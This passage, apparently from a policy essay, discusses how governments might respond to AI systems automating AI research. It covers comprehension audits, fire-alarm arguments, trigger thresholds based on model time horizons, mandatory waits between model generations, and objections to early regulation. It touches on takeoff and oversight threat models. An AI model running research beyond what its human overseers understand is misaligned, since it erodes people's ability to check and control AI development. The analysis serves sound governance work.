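Bodkin and colleagues propose to test that understanding directly. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors would follow a company's research and choose a contribution, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to a training method. They would then question the people responsible, who would have to explain the work without AI help.

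Auditors would expect researchers to thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and the process that led to it, but only to be familiar with the main findings and the analysis of results. Researchers would not have to explain a model's inner workings better than the rest of the field can. The team could divide this knowledge among its members, as long as someone understood each key aspect.

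If the team failed, it would have to stop developing that contribution and any release that depended on it until it could pass. After repeated failures, the company would suspend the unit's permission to release anything, withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards.

There are signs that such audits would find problems. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development. That means Claude completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues also quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who said he barely looked at raw code anymore. They found that people made fewer review comments per line in open-source AI projects as the amount of code rose.

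Comprehension has an advantage over chip counts as a warning sign, because it would fall fastest where AI was doing the most research. Auditing it could also limit progress to the speed at which people learn. If AI produced ten times as many results, a company would have to slow down, hire more reviewers or find better ways to explain the work. But nobody has yet shown that the audits can separate real understanding from rehearsed answers. Passing would also show only that the humans were following the research. A small team might understand every step of a takeoff and carry on, even if society wasn't ready for the results.

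A full-stack takeoff would also need such audits once AI was designing chips and factories, but its longer delays would give people more time to catch up.

### Acting before the signs are clear

Some writers think governments should not wait for a clear warning. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm not only tells people about a fire but also lets everyone know that everyone else knows, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He cites a 1968 experiment in which smoke entered a room where a student was sitting. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky expects people to keep disputing the signs of advanced AI until it arrives, so those who wait for agreement will wait too long.

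Events in 2026 partly support this. Amodei says that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI is already the main cause of faster progress. Others disagree about both the cause and the remedy, even with much more evidence than Yudkowsky had in 2017. But in July, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research, which is closer to a shared alarm than the essay led readers to expect.

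Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger for a software-only takeoff, in which clear public evidence might arrive after the main jump in capabilities. In a gradual full-stack takeoff, a government could wait for some ambiguities to clear, because construction takes years. The argument also doesn't show which early action would help. A poorly designed law could use up political support without affecting the software loop.

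### Preparing now and acting on a trigger

A government that doesn't want to restrict companies yet could agree in advance on the evidence that would make it act. It would pass the law, hire the staff and test the reporting system now, then use its stronger powers if a measure crossed a set level. The level has to leave room for the response:

- Trigger level = dangerous level / 2^(response time / doubling time)

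Suppose officials decided that models with a time horizon of 1,000 hours should not do AI research without strict controls. If the response took five months, they would have to start when models reached about 390 hours. If it took 18 months, they would have to start at 31 hours, which would mean acting almost immediately, because the best public models were already at 27 in November. If the horizon's doubling time fell to 1.8 months, even the five-month response would have to begin at about 150 hours.

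The figure of 1,000 hours is arbitrary, and any real figure would be disputed. In a 2026 survey that Bodkin and colleagues cite, 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but participants doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for it. One said that a more concrete line would be less connected to the abstract risk of an intelligence explosion. Several rough triggers, including ones based on research speed and comprehension, would be harder to evade than one precise number.

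Triggers suit a full-stack takeoff well, since factory output and construction times change slowly enough to measure. For a software-only takeoff, they would work only if the measurements came from inside companies. A trigger linked to public models could fail to activate even after an internal model had passed the threshold.

### Slowing the loop down

Pacing AI development would give governments more time to respond. Amodei's November plan includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. It would also let the government block risky training, though Amodei opposes a general pause. The employees' open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asks for a preparatory international effort on tools that would let governments and companies "deliberately pace" automated development.

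If each round of the software loop takes about three months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen each round to five or six months. A company would complete slightly more than two rounds a year instead of four. The wait would be long enough for the 20 business days of testing in the EU code and a decision on an emergency order, but not for a new law. Officials would have to make sure the model was tested during that time, or the wait would only postpone the problem.

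A company could weaken the rule by giving its researchers a series of models, each stronger than the last but not by enough to count as much stronger. To prevent this, regulators would need to know that each model existed and compare it with the one that started the previous wait, not just with its immediate predecessor.

In a full-stack takeoff, a delay of two or three months would matter little because fabs take years to build, unless AI had already shortened that time. Limits on construction would matter more. A unilateral delay could also let competitors abroad catch up, which is why the letter's signatories want an international effort.

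### The case for holding back

Early rules can be wrong and may be difficult to remove. Chan and colleagues warn that rapid progress could push officials into restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce. Large companies can also afford lawyers and auditors more easily than new ones. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning companies would shape the rules for their own benefit.

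Lawmakers have tried to limit the burden on smaller companies. The July FRONTIER text reserves its outside verifiers for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. While debating SB 53, California's legislature raised the revenue threshold for the bill's stricter duties from $100 million to $500 million. These exemptions answer part of the objection, but a smaller company might discover the more efficient method that starts a software-only takeoff.

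Waiting to regulate is easiest to defend if the physical loops drive a takeoff, because governments could watch the construction, learn from other countries' mistakes and write better rules before the largest gains arrived. If software drives the takeoff, a government that waits for evidence before writing a law must still spend months on rulemaking and hiring while AI improves.

The objection is also stronger against some measures than others. A limit on capability growth could cost companies and customers a great deal if the danger never came. Confidential reports on internal models, and a few evaluators with the right to talk to officials, would cost far less and be easy to end.
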